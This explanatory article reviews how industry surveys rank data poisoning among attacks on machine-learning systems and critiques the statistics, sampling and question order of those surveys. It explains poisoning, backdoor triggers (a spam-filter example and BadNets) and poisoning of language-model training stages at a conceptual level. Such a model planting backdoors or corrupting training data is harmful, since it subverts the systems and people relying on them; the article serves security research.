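# How organizations rank the risk of data poisoning, and how far the surveys can be trusted

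## What is data poisoning, and which attacks is it ranked against?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model performs worse or misbehaves. The study of this and other attacks on machine-learning systems, and of defences against them, is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of such attacks from the US standards agency NIST, traces the first known case of poisoning to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generates signatures for detecting computer worms. Since 2020, researchers have also asked practitioners (the people who build, run, secure or manage these systems at work) how poisoning compares with other attacks, and it has tended to rank at or near the top. The meaning of that ranking depends a good deal on which attacks were listed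 and exactly what practitioners were asked.

Most of the evidence comes from three studies. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organizations about how they protect their models ("the Microsoft interviews"). For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues anonymously surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks and their relevance ("the 139-person survey"). For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners mainly about who can access their data and models ("the 271-person survey").

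### A spam filter and five ways to attack it

A company building a spam filter collects emails that its staff have received, each labelled as spam or legitimate. These labelled emails are the training data. A program works out which words tend to go with which label, and the result is the trained model, in this case little more than a long table of words and scores. The company then switches the model on for incoming mail, which is called deployment. Because spam keeps changing, the company retrains the filter every week on recent mail, including whatever staff have reported as spam.

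In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked much the same set-up in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, using a free filter called SpamBayes. For every word, SpamBayes computes a raw spam score, s / (s + h), where s is the share of spam emails that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate emails that contain it. The score ranges from 0, for a word found only in legitimate emails, to 1, for a word found only in spam. The filter smooths these scores, then combines those of the most informative words in a new email into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels the email legitimate if that number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between.

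An attacker can poison this filter without breaking into the company's systems, by sending it junk mail full of words that legitimate mail uses. The company correctly labels the junk as spam and trains the filter on it, which raises the spam scores of those words. Suppose the training data hold 1,000 emails of each kind, and a supplier's name occurs in ten legitimate emails and in no spam. Its raw score is 0. Adding twenty junk emails that contain the name, about 1% of the total, raises the score to 0.66.

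Nelson and colleagues went further and put an entire English dictionary into each attack email. With 101 of these in a training set of about 10,000, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter. That is only about 1% of the messages, but this understates the attack's size because the emails were so long. At 2% of the messages, they contained about seven times as many words as all the original mail. They also tried a narrower attack that targeted one kind of message. For example, a contractor competing for a job could send spam full of rivals' names and products, so that the filter keeps the rivals' bids out of the inbox.

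A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model, often through poisoned data, that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. To plant one in the spam filter, an attacker might take over a staff account and repeatedly mark emails containing an odd phrase as "not spam". The filter still handles other emails normally, so tests on ordinary mail find nothing wrong. Later the attacker sends a scam containing the phrase, and the filter lets it through. The attacker therefore needs to control both the training data and the input to the deployed model. Vassilev and colleagues know of no other attack in the literature that requires control of both.

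Evasion leaves the model unchanged. The spammer rewrites the message, misspelling telltale words or adding harmless ones, until the trained filter misclassifies it. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Evasion is easy to confuse with poisoning in spam filtering because both attacks arrive by email. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) classes emails designed to get past a spam filter as "adversarial inputs" and uses "data poisoning" only for feeding bad training data to the classifier. In practice, one can tell the two apart by checking whether the attack changed the filter.

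The remaining two attacks require only querying the model and observing its answers. Model stealing means copying a model's behaviour by learning from its answers. To steal a spam filter, the attacker sends thousands of test emails to a mailbox behind it, notes which ones arrive, and trains a second filter on the results. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard, cites a case in which researchers recovered a credit-risk model from a commercial prediction service with 1,150 queries in ten minutes. Membership inference means working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. For a spam filter, that could reveal that the company had received a particular letter from a law firm.

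### Where backdoors go on the list

Technical literature reviews generally treat a backdoor as one kind of poisoning. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) divides poisoning into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same division. Questionnaires tend to list the two separately. In the Microsoft interviews, respondents chose from eleven options that included both "poisoning" and "backdoored ML".

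The likely reason is in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, whose eleven deliberate attacks match the eleven options. Its entry on backdoors describes a dishonest supplier who trains a model for a customer and hides a trigger in it. Its entry on poisoning describes an attacker who needs no special privileges to contaminate the training phase. The entries differ more in who the attacker is than in the technique, and that distinction doesn't hold up very well. The catalogue's example of a backdoor is a road-sign classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign has a certain sticker on it. That example comes from *BadNets*, which Vassilev and colleagues list as the first backdoor *poisoning* attack. *BadNets* added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels.

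How a survey groups attacks can affect the count. Each respondent in the interviews could choose only one attack, and ten chose poisoning while four chose backdoored ML. A single category covering both might have received fourteen answers, though someone who chose backdoored ML because they distrust a supplier is not necessarily afraid of tainted data. If the interviewers had instead offered indiscriminate and targeted poisoning as separate options, the ten poisoning answers could have been split between them.

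The 139-person survey has the same split. It defines backdoors as "a variant of poisoning" but asks about them in a separate question, and it leaves them out of its analysis of people's reasons because they are so similar to poisoning. Definitions also shift when later writers cite the results. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* cites industry surveys to support the statement that poisoning is the largest concern, but it defines poisoning more broadly than the option the interviewed organizations were given.

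"Training data" is a loose term too. A spam filter has one set of it, but large language models are trained in several stages. Zhao and colleagues list these as pre-training, fine-tuning and preference alignment, and an attacker could try to poison the data for any of them. Two survey respondents who both tick "poisoning" may therefore have quite different events in mind.

### Concern, likelihood, exposure and occurrence

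Suppose the company's security manager worries a lot about poisoning because one lost bid would cost a year's income. That is concern, meaning how worrying or relevant a respondent says an attack is. The same manager may well think an attack in the coming year is unlikely, and that is an estimate of likelihood. Exposure means that an outsider has the access to data or model that the attack needs, regardless of anyone's opinion. This filter trains on mail from outside, so anybody with an email account has that access. Occurrence is whether somebody has actually poisoned the filter. The manager may not know, because a poisoned filter is hard to tell apart from one that simply works badly.

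A high relevance rating doesn't always mean that an attack is likely. A hospital that trains a model only on its own records may give outsiders no way to tamper with the data, but its staff may still rate poisoning as highly relevant because a wrong prediction could hurt a patient. That would be a reasonable judgment about the consequences of an attack, but it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast.

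The three studies put different questions, and it helps to see which of the four each question is about.

| What the answer describes | What respondents had to say | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Which attack would affect their organization the most | Microsoft interviews |
| Concern | How relevant a described threat is to their work | 139-person survey |
| Estimated likelihood | How high they put the risk of an attack on their AI systems within 12 months, from 1 to 5 | 139-person survey |
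| Exposure | Whether third parties can reach the training data, the deployed model's inputs or the model | 271-person survey |
| Occurrence | Whether they have already experienced an attack | 139-person survey and 271-person survey |

The likelihood question in the 139-person survey covers all attacks on an organization's AI together, so no respondent estimated the odds of poisoning in particular. In that survey, "threat exposure" means attacks experienced, which is occurrence, whereas the 2024 study examines exposure in the sense of access. Grosse and colleagues explain in the 2024 study that they looked at access because people had reported cases of poisoning, but no one knew what fraction of companies gave outsiders access to their training data, and therefore how many were open to the attack.

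### Three ways of asking

The Microsoft interviewers went through the list of attacks with each organization and had respondents pick the top one rather than rank them all. The answers show which attack was the most common first choice, but little else. An attack that everybody placed second would get no votes, and a respondent who was very worried about poisoning counts the same as one who thought it slightly worse than the rest. Splitting or merging the options also distorts the results most in this format, because each respondent can choose only one.

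Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, used a variant of this format in an online survey of 12 professionals. The eight who had worked with neural networks chose the description that best fitted an attack on one, and five chose poisoning. With eight people, one different answer would change the result by 12.5 percentage points. The question also differs because it measures which attack people think of as typical, and they may not be especially worried about that attack.

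In the 139-person survey, respondents rated each attack separately. They read a two-sentence description that left out the attack's name, then rated the attack on a scale from "irrelevant" to "very relevant" or answered that they didn't know or didn't understand. A high rating for backdoors doesn't lower the rating for poisoning. Besides ranking the attacks, the ratings can therefore show that two are practically tied or that people consider all of them relevant.

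Some people will call any threat relevant if it sounds bad enough. To detect this, Grosse and colleagues included a made-up threat as a control, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. If the real attacks score no higher than the control, the ratings are worth very little. A question's position in the questionnaire can also change how people answer it (an order effect), and everyone saw the attacks in the same order, with poisoning first.

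The third way is to ask an open question that names no attacks. The 139-person survey opens with a question about the most pressing security challenges in the respondent's daily work and AI systems, placed before any mention of a specific attack to avoid suggesting answers. The responses show what people already have in mind. They are also the only ones of the three in which poisoning has to compete with ordinary security problems such as stolen passwords and data leaks. An organization could put poisoning first on a list made up entirely of attacks on machine learning and still rarely think about it.

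The open question has a weakness too, because respondents can't name an attack they have never heard of. Many replies are also vague. Some respondents wrote only "data security" or "data leak", and the researchers could not tell whether they meant poisoning, privacy or poor data. A low count of unprompted mentions could therefore mean either that practitioners have considered poisoning and are not concerned about it, or that nobody has yet described it to them.

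## Where does the claim that poisoning is the leading concern come from?

Most papers that call poisoning the leading concern in industry rely on the Microsoft interviews, whose findings Siva Kumar and colleagues first released in February 2020. Ten of the organizations they spoke to picked poisoning as the attack that would affect them most. The ranking was a side result. The paper's abstract doesn't mention poisoning, and most of the text is about the tools and procedures that protect ordinary software but have no equivalent yet in machine learning.

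### The 28 organizations

The sample ranged from Fortune 500 companies to small businesses, non-profits and government bodies. Eighteen organizations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten were small or medium-sized. The researchers interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each organization, who were sometimes the same person. They included only organizations with fairly mature machine-learning work. Sixteen organizations built models with toolkits such as TensorFlow, ten rented machine learning as a service from providers such as Amazon, and two built everything from scratch.

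By the researchers' count, 22 of the 28 organizations worked in security-sensitive fields, including ten in cybersecurity, five in healthcare and four in government. The other six worked in social media analytics, publishing, agriculture, urban planning, food processing and translation. None of the 28 was a startup, and most had their headquarters in the United States or Europe.

Poisoning may well have ranked higher because so many of the surveyed organizations work in cybersecurity, where attackers can often reach the data that products learn from. A malware detector, for instance, trains on suspicious files. NIST (2024), in an earlier edition of its taxonomy of attacks, points out that attackers can submit such files to the platforms that collect them. A food manufacturer that trains a model on readings from its own machines has less reason to worry about poisoning.

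### One choice from eleven attacks

Each organization answered the question "Which attack would affect your org the most?" by choosing one of the eleven attacks. The question is about impact, which is only one part of risk.

| Attack | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion (working back from a model's answers to private data behind it) | 4 |
| Backdoored ML | 4 |
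| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Adversarial examples in the physical world, such as altered road signs | 0 |
| Reprogramming a system to do a task its owner never intended | 0 |
| A dishonest provider recovering a customer's training data | 0 |
| Attacking the machine-learning supply chain | 0 |
| Exploiting ordinary flaws in the software a model depends on | 0 |

The answers add up to 29, one more than the 28 organizations interviewed. Siva Kumar and colleagues don't explain this, even in their March 2021 revision. Their breakdown of organizations by field also adds up to 29, because it lists 23 in security-sensitive fields where the text has 22. The breakdowns by size and by method of building models both add up to 28. Perhaps the researchers counted one organization twice because it belonged to two fields, or interviewed a 29th and left it out of some totals.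 A developer and a security person at the same organization could also have given different answers, though that wouldn't explain the extra entry in the list of fields. The discrepancy hardly affects the ranking, because poisoning would still lead with nine votes if the extra one were taken from its total.

How the attacks are grouped matters more. Counting the backdoor votes as poisoning would give it 14 votes, from half of the organizations. Model inversion and membership inference, which both expose private data, have seven votes together. Adding model stealing gives 13 votes for attacks that extract something from a finished model, more than poisoning has without the backdoor votes.

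The researchers seem to have had a grouping like this in mind. Just after remarking that poisoning has caught companies' attention, they write that organizations "care most about attacks that can lead to potential breach of privacy". Someone could cite the same paper to argue that privacy is industry's leading concern.

The labels may also have affected the organizations' choices. The researchers gave the same example, the *BadNets* paper, for both backdoored models and attacks on the supply chain, yet four organizations chose backdoored models and none chose supply chain attacks.

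### How far ahead is poisoning?

Ten of the 28 organizations (36%) chose poisoning, making it the most common answer but well short of a majority. With so few organizations, the true share in a wider population could be quite different. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the plausible range when a sample is small, runs from about 21% to 54%. For model stealing, which got six votes, the interval runs from about 10% to 40%, overlapping much of the range for poisoning.

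A sign test compares the two attacks more directly, using only the 16 organizations that chose either poisoning (10) or model stealing (6). If the two attacks were equally popular in the wider population, a split at least this lopsided would appear in about 45% of such samples (p = 0.45). Counting backdoors as poisoning makes the split 14 to 6 and lowers p to about 0.12, which is still weak evidence of a difference.

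The interviews show a clearer gap between poisoning and evasion. Ten organizations chose poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples, a split that gives a p-value of about 0.04. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because it is easy to find one striking gap in a table of eleven rows after seeing the numbers.

All of these calculations assume a random sample, but the researchers didn't choose the organizations at random. The intervals account for chance variation but not for a sample that overrepresents some kinds of organizations. Suppose that seven of the ten votes for poisoning came from the ten cybersecurity organizations. Poisoning would then be the first choice of 70% of that group but only 17% of the other 18 organizations. If cybersecurity firms make up 2% of all organizations that use machine learning, about 18% of the whole population would rank poisoning first, below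 the bottom of the interval.

That example is invented, and the bias could run the other way. Nobody can check, because Siva Kumar and colleagues didn't break down the votes by field. They also didn't say how they found the organizations. If they went through Microsoft's customers and contacts, as seems likely, the 28 may resemble each other in ways that make them less informative than 28 unrelated organizations.

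### What the interviewees knew about the attacks

Only five of the 28 organizations claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Most of the others therefore chose from a list of attacks they didn't know well, with an interviewer to take them through it. One respondent called ordinary software attacks a "known unknown" and attacks on the organization's models an "unknown unknown".

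All 28 organizations told the interviewers that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but they were focused on other threats. A security analyst named malware and spearphishing (scam emails tailored to the recipient) as the top threats and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Only six organizations, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. Ten had picked poisoning as the worst attack on the list, so at least four of those weren't ready to assign anyone to it.

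Many security analysts also assumed that someone else had already handled the problem. They expected the algorithms in toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to resist manipulation, presumably because large companies had released them. One organization that rented machine learning as a service expected the provider to handle it. Organizations could make these assumptions and still vote for poisoning, because the vote was about which attack sounded worst to them. They could answer that without ever having examined their own training data.

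### Tay, and whether it was poisoned

Siva Kumar and colleagues write that poisoning has caught the attention of companies "perhaps because of the cultural significance of Tay".

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to pick up language from the people who talked to it. Within hours, users had it posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. On March 25, Microsoft's Peter Lee apologized on the company's blog. He blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who had exploited a weakness that Microsoft had overlooked, but he didn't explain what the weakness was.

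Whether Tay was poisoned depends on how it came to produce the offensive messages. Users dictated some of them by telling Tay to "repeat after me". That didn't change the model, so it wasn't poisoning. Tay may also have learned from hostile conversations and then sent offensive messages to users who hadn't asked for them. In that case its users did poison it, much as junk mail can poison a spam filter. Both may have happened, and Microsoft's apology doesn't include enough detail to show how much each contributed. Users probably both poisoned Tay and abused a badly chosen feature, but there is little public evidence of the poisoning.

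Researchers have usually been less careful. Siva Kumar and colleagues call Tay the victim of a poisoning attack, and the only source they cite on Tay is the apology. As Microsoft employees, they may have known more. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* both use Tay as evidence that attackers already poison systems in practice. Both report in a single sentence that Tay was supposed to learn language from its users but learned offensive statements instead, and neither explains how that happened.

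The evidence that Tay explains the votes comes from only one respondent, a medium-sized financial technology company that used machine learning to suggest financial products. It told the interviewers that it worried about inappropriate recommendations "like attack on Tay". The others who voted for poisoning may have had different reasons. Tay may also have come up because the interviewers worked for the company that built it.

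An attack's fame doesn't explain the rest of the table very well either. Adversarial examples in the physical world "resonated with the respondents", yet nobody chose them. The researchers suspect that this was because the organizations had no cars or drones to attack. If so, respondents were thinking about their own systems rather than just picking the best-known attack. Microsoft didn't run the later 139-person survey, but that survey produced a similar ranking. This is weak evidence against the idea that Microsoft's presence produced the result.

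### How the finding changed as others repeated it

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute put a misleading summary of Siva Kumar and colleagues' paper online a week before they presented it at an IEEE workshop on May 21, 2020. The institute's *Research summary* (2020) said "most organizations" where the researchers had reported ten out of 28. It also listed model inversion among the attacks that received less attention, although model inversion had tied for third place, and it changed the researchers' "perhaps" about Tay to "probably".

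In June 2020, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues called poisoning "the number one concern" of industry practitioners in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* This is defensible if it means that poisoning was the most common answer. But their introduction also describes the 28 organizations as "significantly more afraid" of poisoning than of other attacks on machine learning. "Significantly" suggests a statistical result, but the interviewers reported no statistical test, and poisoning's lead over model stealing would not be statistically significant. The sentence also attributes to all 28 organizations a choice that at most ten of them made.

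Schwarzschild and colleagues used the claim to motivate a paper whose experiments were fairly reassuring. They reproduced two published poisoning attacks on image classifiers. The attacks succeeded 92% and 88% of the time under roughly their original test conditions, but only 51% and 19% of the time when the target models were trained with more standard methods.

Other writers widened the group that the finding describes. In the 139-person survey, Grosse and colleagues still attribute it to the 28 organizations. Cinà and colleagues leave out the number and write that the interviews revealed poisoning to be the "most feared threat faced today" by companies that work with machine learning. Their 2022 article thus applies the finding to companies in general and presents it as current, although the sample was hand-picked, included non-profits and government bodies, and was interviewed in 2020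 or earlier. Its six authors also worked on *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, which calls poisoning the largest concern for machine learning in industry, and one of them, Grosse, worked on the 139-person survey, so the three papers are not independent sources for the claim.

The claim's meaning changed most in January 2024, when NIST wrote that a Microsoft report had revealed poisoning to be considered "the most critical vulnerability" of machine-learning systems deployed in production. This is apparently the report on the 28 interviews. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, which testers can look for and measure, but the interviewers only asked people which attack would affect them most and didn't test any systems.

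*AI Under Fire*, a blog post about the NIST taxonomy by the security vendor Venafi, went further by claiming that Microsoft itself had "dubbed" poisoning the most critical vulnerability. The words it credited to Microsoft are NIST's. After two retellings, the first choice of about ten organizations had become Microsoft's own technical verdict. In the next edition, NIST (2025) replaced its original sentence with the statement that poisoning attacks have recently "gained more attention in industry applications", which is closer to what the interviews can support.

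The interviews' main result, that organizations lacked the means to protect their models, has also been reported inconsistently, starting in the paper itself. In the introduction, Siva Kumar and colleagues write that 25 of the 28 organizations didn't have the right tools. In the findings, they give the figure as 22 of 25, excluding three government organizations that gave no satisfactory answer. Adding those three to the 22 gives 25, so the introduction seems to count them as lacking the tools.

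A year later, a Microsoft engineer whom the paper thanks for support gave a conference talk titled *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021). Anderson's summary of the talk cites a recent survey in which "almost 90% of corporations and government entities" reported that they were not equipped to protect their models. Anderson doesn't name the survey, but it is very likely the same one, since 22 of 25 is 88% and 25 of 28 is 89%. Without the sample size, the percentage sounds like the result of a much larger study. The mention of government is especially shaky because the sample included four government organizations, and three of them were the ones that didn't properly answer.

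Kakkad and colleagues (2026) wrote that the majority of machine-learning engineers and incident responders "lacked the skills" to secure their systems. The original figure was about a lack of tools, although few organizations had a working knowledge of the field, which gives the newer wording some support.

The questionnaire in *A practical perspective on adversarial machine learning* (2022) also drew on this ranking, using the six attacks that ranked highest in the Microsoft interviews. Only those six had received any votes, so the one-choice rule limited which attacks the new respondents could rate.

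## Does a larger questionnaire confirm the ranking?

The larger questionnaire was part of the 139-person survey. *Why do so?* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a short workshop paper, reported its first results, and a longer paper contains the full statistics. Poisoning again ranked first, with a mean rating of 2.37, followed by evasion at 1.99. In the longer paper, Grosse and colleagues call poisoning's place as companies' most feared attack "a finding we confirm". They are much more cautious about its lead in the appendix, where the figures suggest that a good part of the lead comes from people who never rated the later attacks.

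### Who answered

The researchers first asked people they knew, then advertised on social media. They found that direct messages worked better, so they joined several online communities for machine-learning practitioners to message members on Slack. One of these communities had formed around the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for attacking and defending machine-learning models, so its members were presumably already interested in the subject.

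The researchers offered no payment because they didn't want people to take part for the money. But people who volunteer ten minutes for a survey on AI security probably care about it more than most of their colleagues. Nine other people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, had never come across the topic or didn't find it relevant to their field. They might well have given the attacks low ratings. The researchers don't report how many people they messaged, so it is hard to tell how many others declined for similar reasons.

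Recruiting like this probably raised the ratings of all the attacks, but there is no obvious reason it would favor poisoning over evasion. The mix of industries could matter more for the ranking. Ten of the 28 organizations in the Microsoft interviews (36%) worked in cybersecurity, whereas only 15 of the 139 survey respondents (11%) worked in IT security. If poisoning really leads in the survey, the large share of cybersecurity firms can't fully explain why it ranked first in the Microsoft interviews.

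Of the "139 industrial practitioners" the paper describes, 35 were academics with no industry experience. Grosse and colleagues could identify them because they gave different links to different groups. They report the academics as less than a quarter of the sample, but the share is slightly more than a quarter. An academic who studies poisoning could truthfully call it very relevant to their work.

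### Six descriptions in a fixed order

Respondents first answered the question about pressing security challenges, then questions about attacks experienced, the risk of an attack in the next 12 months and their organization's defenses. They read the descriptions of five attacks and the made-up control only after answering these questions. They rated each one and explained the rating in a text box before moving on to the next.

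| Order | Attack | What the description covered | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poisoning | Altering training data to make the deployed model perform worse | 2.37 | 1.36 |
| 2 | Evasion | Altering the data given to a trained model to make it perform worse | 1.99 | 1.61 |
| 3 | Backdoor | Altering training data so that a pattern in the input produces a chosen output | 1.76 | 1.73 |
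| 4 | Control item | Altering training data so that a pattern in it deletes the model | 0.26 | 1.85 |
| 5 | Membership inference | Working out whether a record was in the training data | 1.71 | 1.81 |
| 6 | Model stealing | Copying a model by querying it repeatedly | 1.71 | 1.79 |

The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around the mean. Only the description of backdoors named the attack.

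Poisoning's lead over the other attacks looks modest when expressed as a probability. The researchers used the Mann–Whitney U test, which in effect compares every rating of one attack with every rating of another. Their results imply that a randomly chosen poisoning rating would be higher than a randomly chosen evasion rating about 56% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure is about 60% against backdoors, membership inference or model stealing, and 82% against the control item. The p-value for poisoning against evasion is 0.05, right at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the other comparisons with poisoning are clearly significant. The other four attacks don't differ significantly from one another.

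The test assumes that the two sets of ratings came from separate groups, but the same 139 people supplied both. A paired test, which compares each person's two ratings, would have suited the data better and might have found stronger evidence of a difference. It still couldn't have shown whether the difference came from the attacks or from the order in which people saw them.

### Why the researchers withheld the result

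In the appendix, Grosse and colleagues explain that they left the significance of poisoning's lead out of their main findings because they couldn't randomize the order of the attacks. They assume the difference arose because respondents got tired, but suggest that poisoning may instead really be the most feared attack, as the Microsoft interviews had found. In the main text, they give only the second explanation and present it as confirmation. The appendix's account is sounder, because the survey can't separate the two explanations when the attacks appear in a single fixed order.

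Leaving out the control item, each attack in the questionnaire scored lower than the one before it, except for the last two, which tied. Only two of the 120 possible orders of the five attacks fit this pattern, so it would occur in about one survey in 60 if position had nothing to do with the ratings. This suggests that question order influenced the ratings, but the researchers may also have put the attacks they thought most important first, and respondents may have agreed with them.

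The rest of the ranking only partly matches Microsoft's. Evasion came second in the survey but had received the fewest votes of these five attacks in the interviews. Model stealing came second in the interviews but tied for last in the survey, which also presented it last. Backdoors came third in both, although in the interviews they tied with model inversion, which wasn't on the questionnaire. The studies asked different questions, so their rankings needn't match. Still, the fact that both put the same attack first is weak confirmation, because first place is the most susceptible to an order effect.

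Besides tiring respondents, earlier questions can change what they compare a later one with. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide based on the center's own polling, gives an example from 2003 in which 37% of Americans supported legal agreements giving gay couples the rights of married couples. Support was 45% when the question came right after one about same-sex marriage. In the 139-person survey, respondents had nothing to compare poisoning with, but they read about evasion immediately after rating poisoning. The two descriptions open with the same words, except that one has "training data" and the other "test data". Five people who explained a low rating for evasion wrote about training data, so they had apparently confused the two.

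The usual remedy for order effects is to show the items to each person in a different random order. As Pew Research Center points out, this spreads the effects evenly over the items rather than removing them. With 139 people and six descriptions, about 23 people would have seen each description first. Comparing those first ratings would have shown whether poisoning leads when every attack is rated first. The researchers randomized the answer options in their multiple-choice questions, so they knew about the problem, but they kept the attacks in a fixed order.

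### How missing answers could create the lead

People could leave a rating blank, or answer that they didn't know or didn't understand the threat. Averages normally exclude these answers, but the appendix reports 139 ratings for every attack, and Grosse and colleagues write there that "we encode replies without rating as well". They don't say what numbers they assigned to these replies, although the results contain several clues.

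The rating scale almost certainly ran from 1 (irrelevant) to 4 (very relevant). Respondents from IT security gave poisoning a mean of exactly 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.97. If 3 were the highest rating, they would all have had to choose it, and the standard deviation would be 0. The control item's mean among women was −0.15, below any real rating, so some non-answers must have been counted as negative numbers. The code was probably −1, since the appendix includes a category labeled −1 for the question on the risk of an attack, which had a scale from 1 to 5.

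The standard deviations support the same conclusion, because all except the one for poisoning are too large for ratings between 1 and 4. If such ratings have a mean M, their standard deviation can't exceed the square root of (4 − M)(M − 1), which is reached when everyone chooses either 1 or 4. For model stealing, with a mean of 1.71, that limit is 1.28, but the published figure is 1.79. The figures for evasion, backdoors and membership inference also exceed their limits.

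A small difference in the number of missing answers would then change the mean a lot, and poisoning could rank first simply because more people had rated it. Suppose the people who rated each attack gave it an average of 2.6, making all five equally relevant, and each missing rating counted as −1. If 6% of the ratings for an attack were missing, its mean would be 0.94 × 2.6 − 0.06 = 2.38, almost exactly the published score for poisoning. If 25% were missing, the mean would be 0.75 × 2.6 − 0.25 = 1.70, almost exactly the score for membership inference and model stealing.

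The missing shares in that example are guesses, but the published standard deviations can be used to estimate them. If a share m of respondents gave no rating and the rest averaged a, the published mean should equal (1 − m)a − m. If the real ratings also had a standard deviation of 1, close to the 0.97 in the IT security group, the square of the published standard deviation should equal (1 − m) + m(1 − m)(a + 1)². This gives two equations for each attack, with m and a as the unknowns.

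| Attack | Published mean | Estimated share with no rating | Estimated mean among people who gave a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.37 | 8% | 2.64 |
| Evasion | 1.99 | 16% | 2.58 |
| Backdoor | 1.76 | 23% | 2.56 |
| Membership inference | 1.71 | 26% | 2.64 |
| Model stealing | 1.71 | 25% | 2.62 |

Under these assumptions, the lead disappears. Poisoning ties with membership inference, and the highest and lowest scores differ by only 0.08. This is a reconstruction, and Grosse and colleagues don't appear to have published the individual answers needed to check it.

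The answers in the text boxes fit the reconstruction reasonably well. Grosse and colleagues list how many people explained a high or low rating for each attack: 120 for poisoning, 103 for evasion, 92 for backdoors, 90 for membership inference and 85 for model stealing. People therefore answered less as they went on. More people may have given ratings than these counts show, because someone may choose a rating and skip the explanation. People generally skip open questions more often than questions with fixed answers, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*. But everyone who explained a rating presumably gave one, so at most 19 people failed to rate poisoning and at most 54 failed to rate model stealing. The reconstruction's estimates of about 10 and 35 are within these limits.

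The weakest assumption is that every non-answer counted as −1. The researchers might have used −1 for "I don't know" and −2 for "I don't understand". If all the non-answers counted as −2, the same calculation would give poisoning a mean of 2.57 among people who rated it, against 2.33 to 2.41 for the other attacks. Poisoning would then lead by about 0.2, less than half the published lead. The true lead could be anywhere from zero to about 0.2, or somewhat outside this range if opinions were more divided on some attacks than on others.

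Another way to compare the attacks is to count only people who explained their rating, which excludes anyone who gave no rating. Of the 120 people who explained their rating of poisoning, 69 (58%) had rated it high. For the other attacks, the share ranged from 47% for backdoors to 53% for model stealing. Poisoning still ranks first, but with groups of about 100 people, a five-point lead could easily be due to chance.

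### Did the control item work?

Grosse and colleagues included the control item to check that respondents were paying attention. In the longer paper, they report that some respondents were highly concerned about it, but that it scored significantly lower than all five real attacks. At first sight, this is good evidence that respondents were distinguishing between the threats.

However, the mean of 0.26 for the control, an invented threat, is below the lowest possible rating, so much of that low score must come from people who gave no rating. Any estimate of how the others rated it depends heavily on how non-answers were coded. If they counted as −1, the published mean and standard deviation imply that about two-thirds of respondents gave no rating and the rest averaged at least 2.3, which would put the invented threat not far below the real ones. If they counted as −2, a little over a third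 gave no rating and the rest averaged about 1.5, which seems more believable.

Refusing to rate the control was reasonable, because its description makes little sense. It refers first to deleting "an untrained model" and then to deleting the model after training. The item probably identified some people who weren't reading carefully, but it is less useful for testing whether respondents would be alarmed by any threat that sounds plausible. An invented attack with a coherent description would have been a better test of that.

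### What people named before seeing the list

The open question at the start avoids the problems of order and missing ratings. Almost everyone (93.5%) answered it, and two of the researchers sorted the answers into categories. One answer could mention several challenges, so the counts below are of mentions, not people.

| Type of challenge | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Data issues, such as leaks, sensitive records and sharing | 52 |
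| Conventional security, such as access control and flaws in software libraries | 35 |
| Adversarial machine learning | 21 |
| Security within the organization, such as convincing managers of a risk | 20 |
| Privacy | 16 |
| Ordinary machine-learning problems, such as models that are hard to explain | 10 |

The 21 mentions of adversarial machine learning include seven of poisoning, three of evasion and one of model stealing. Poisoning leads again, but its lead over evasion could easily be due to chance (sign test, p = 0.34). At most seven people, or 5% of the sample, named poisoning, while at least 69, about ten times as many, rated it highly once they had read a description of it.

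Some of the vaguer answers about data may have referred to poisoning. Even if all 17 mentions of "data security" did, poisoning would have had 24 mentions, still fewer than conventional security. The 11 mentions of data leaks are less likely to have referred to poisoning, which involves inserting bad data rather than taking data out.

Even the seven mentions may have been partly prompted by the welcome page, which Grosse and colleagues reproduce in the workshop paper. Its examples of what they were looking for included altered data that forces wrong outputs and "manipulated data to change trained models". These examples describe evasion and poisoning without using the terms, and those were the two attacks that people went on to name most often. The page did not mention model stealing or membership inference.

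One respondent mentioned evasion and poisoning only to say that they were "not as prevalent" as traditional cyberattacks. If the researchers counted that answer among the seven mentions of poisoning, at least one of the seven did not express concern.

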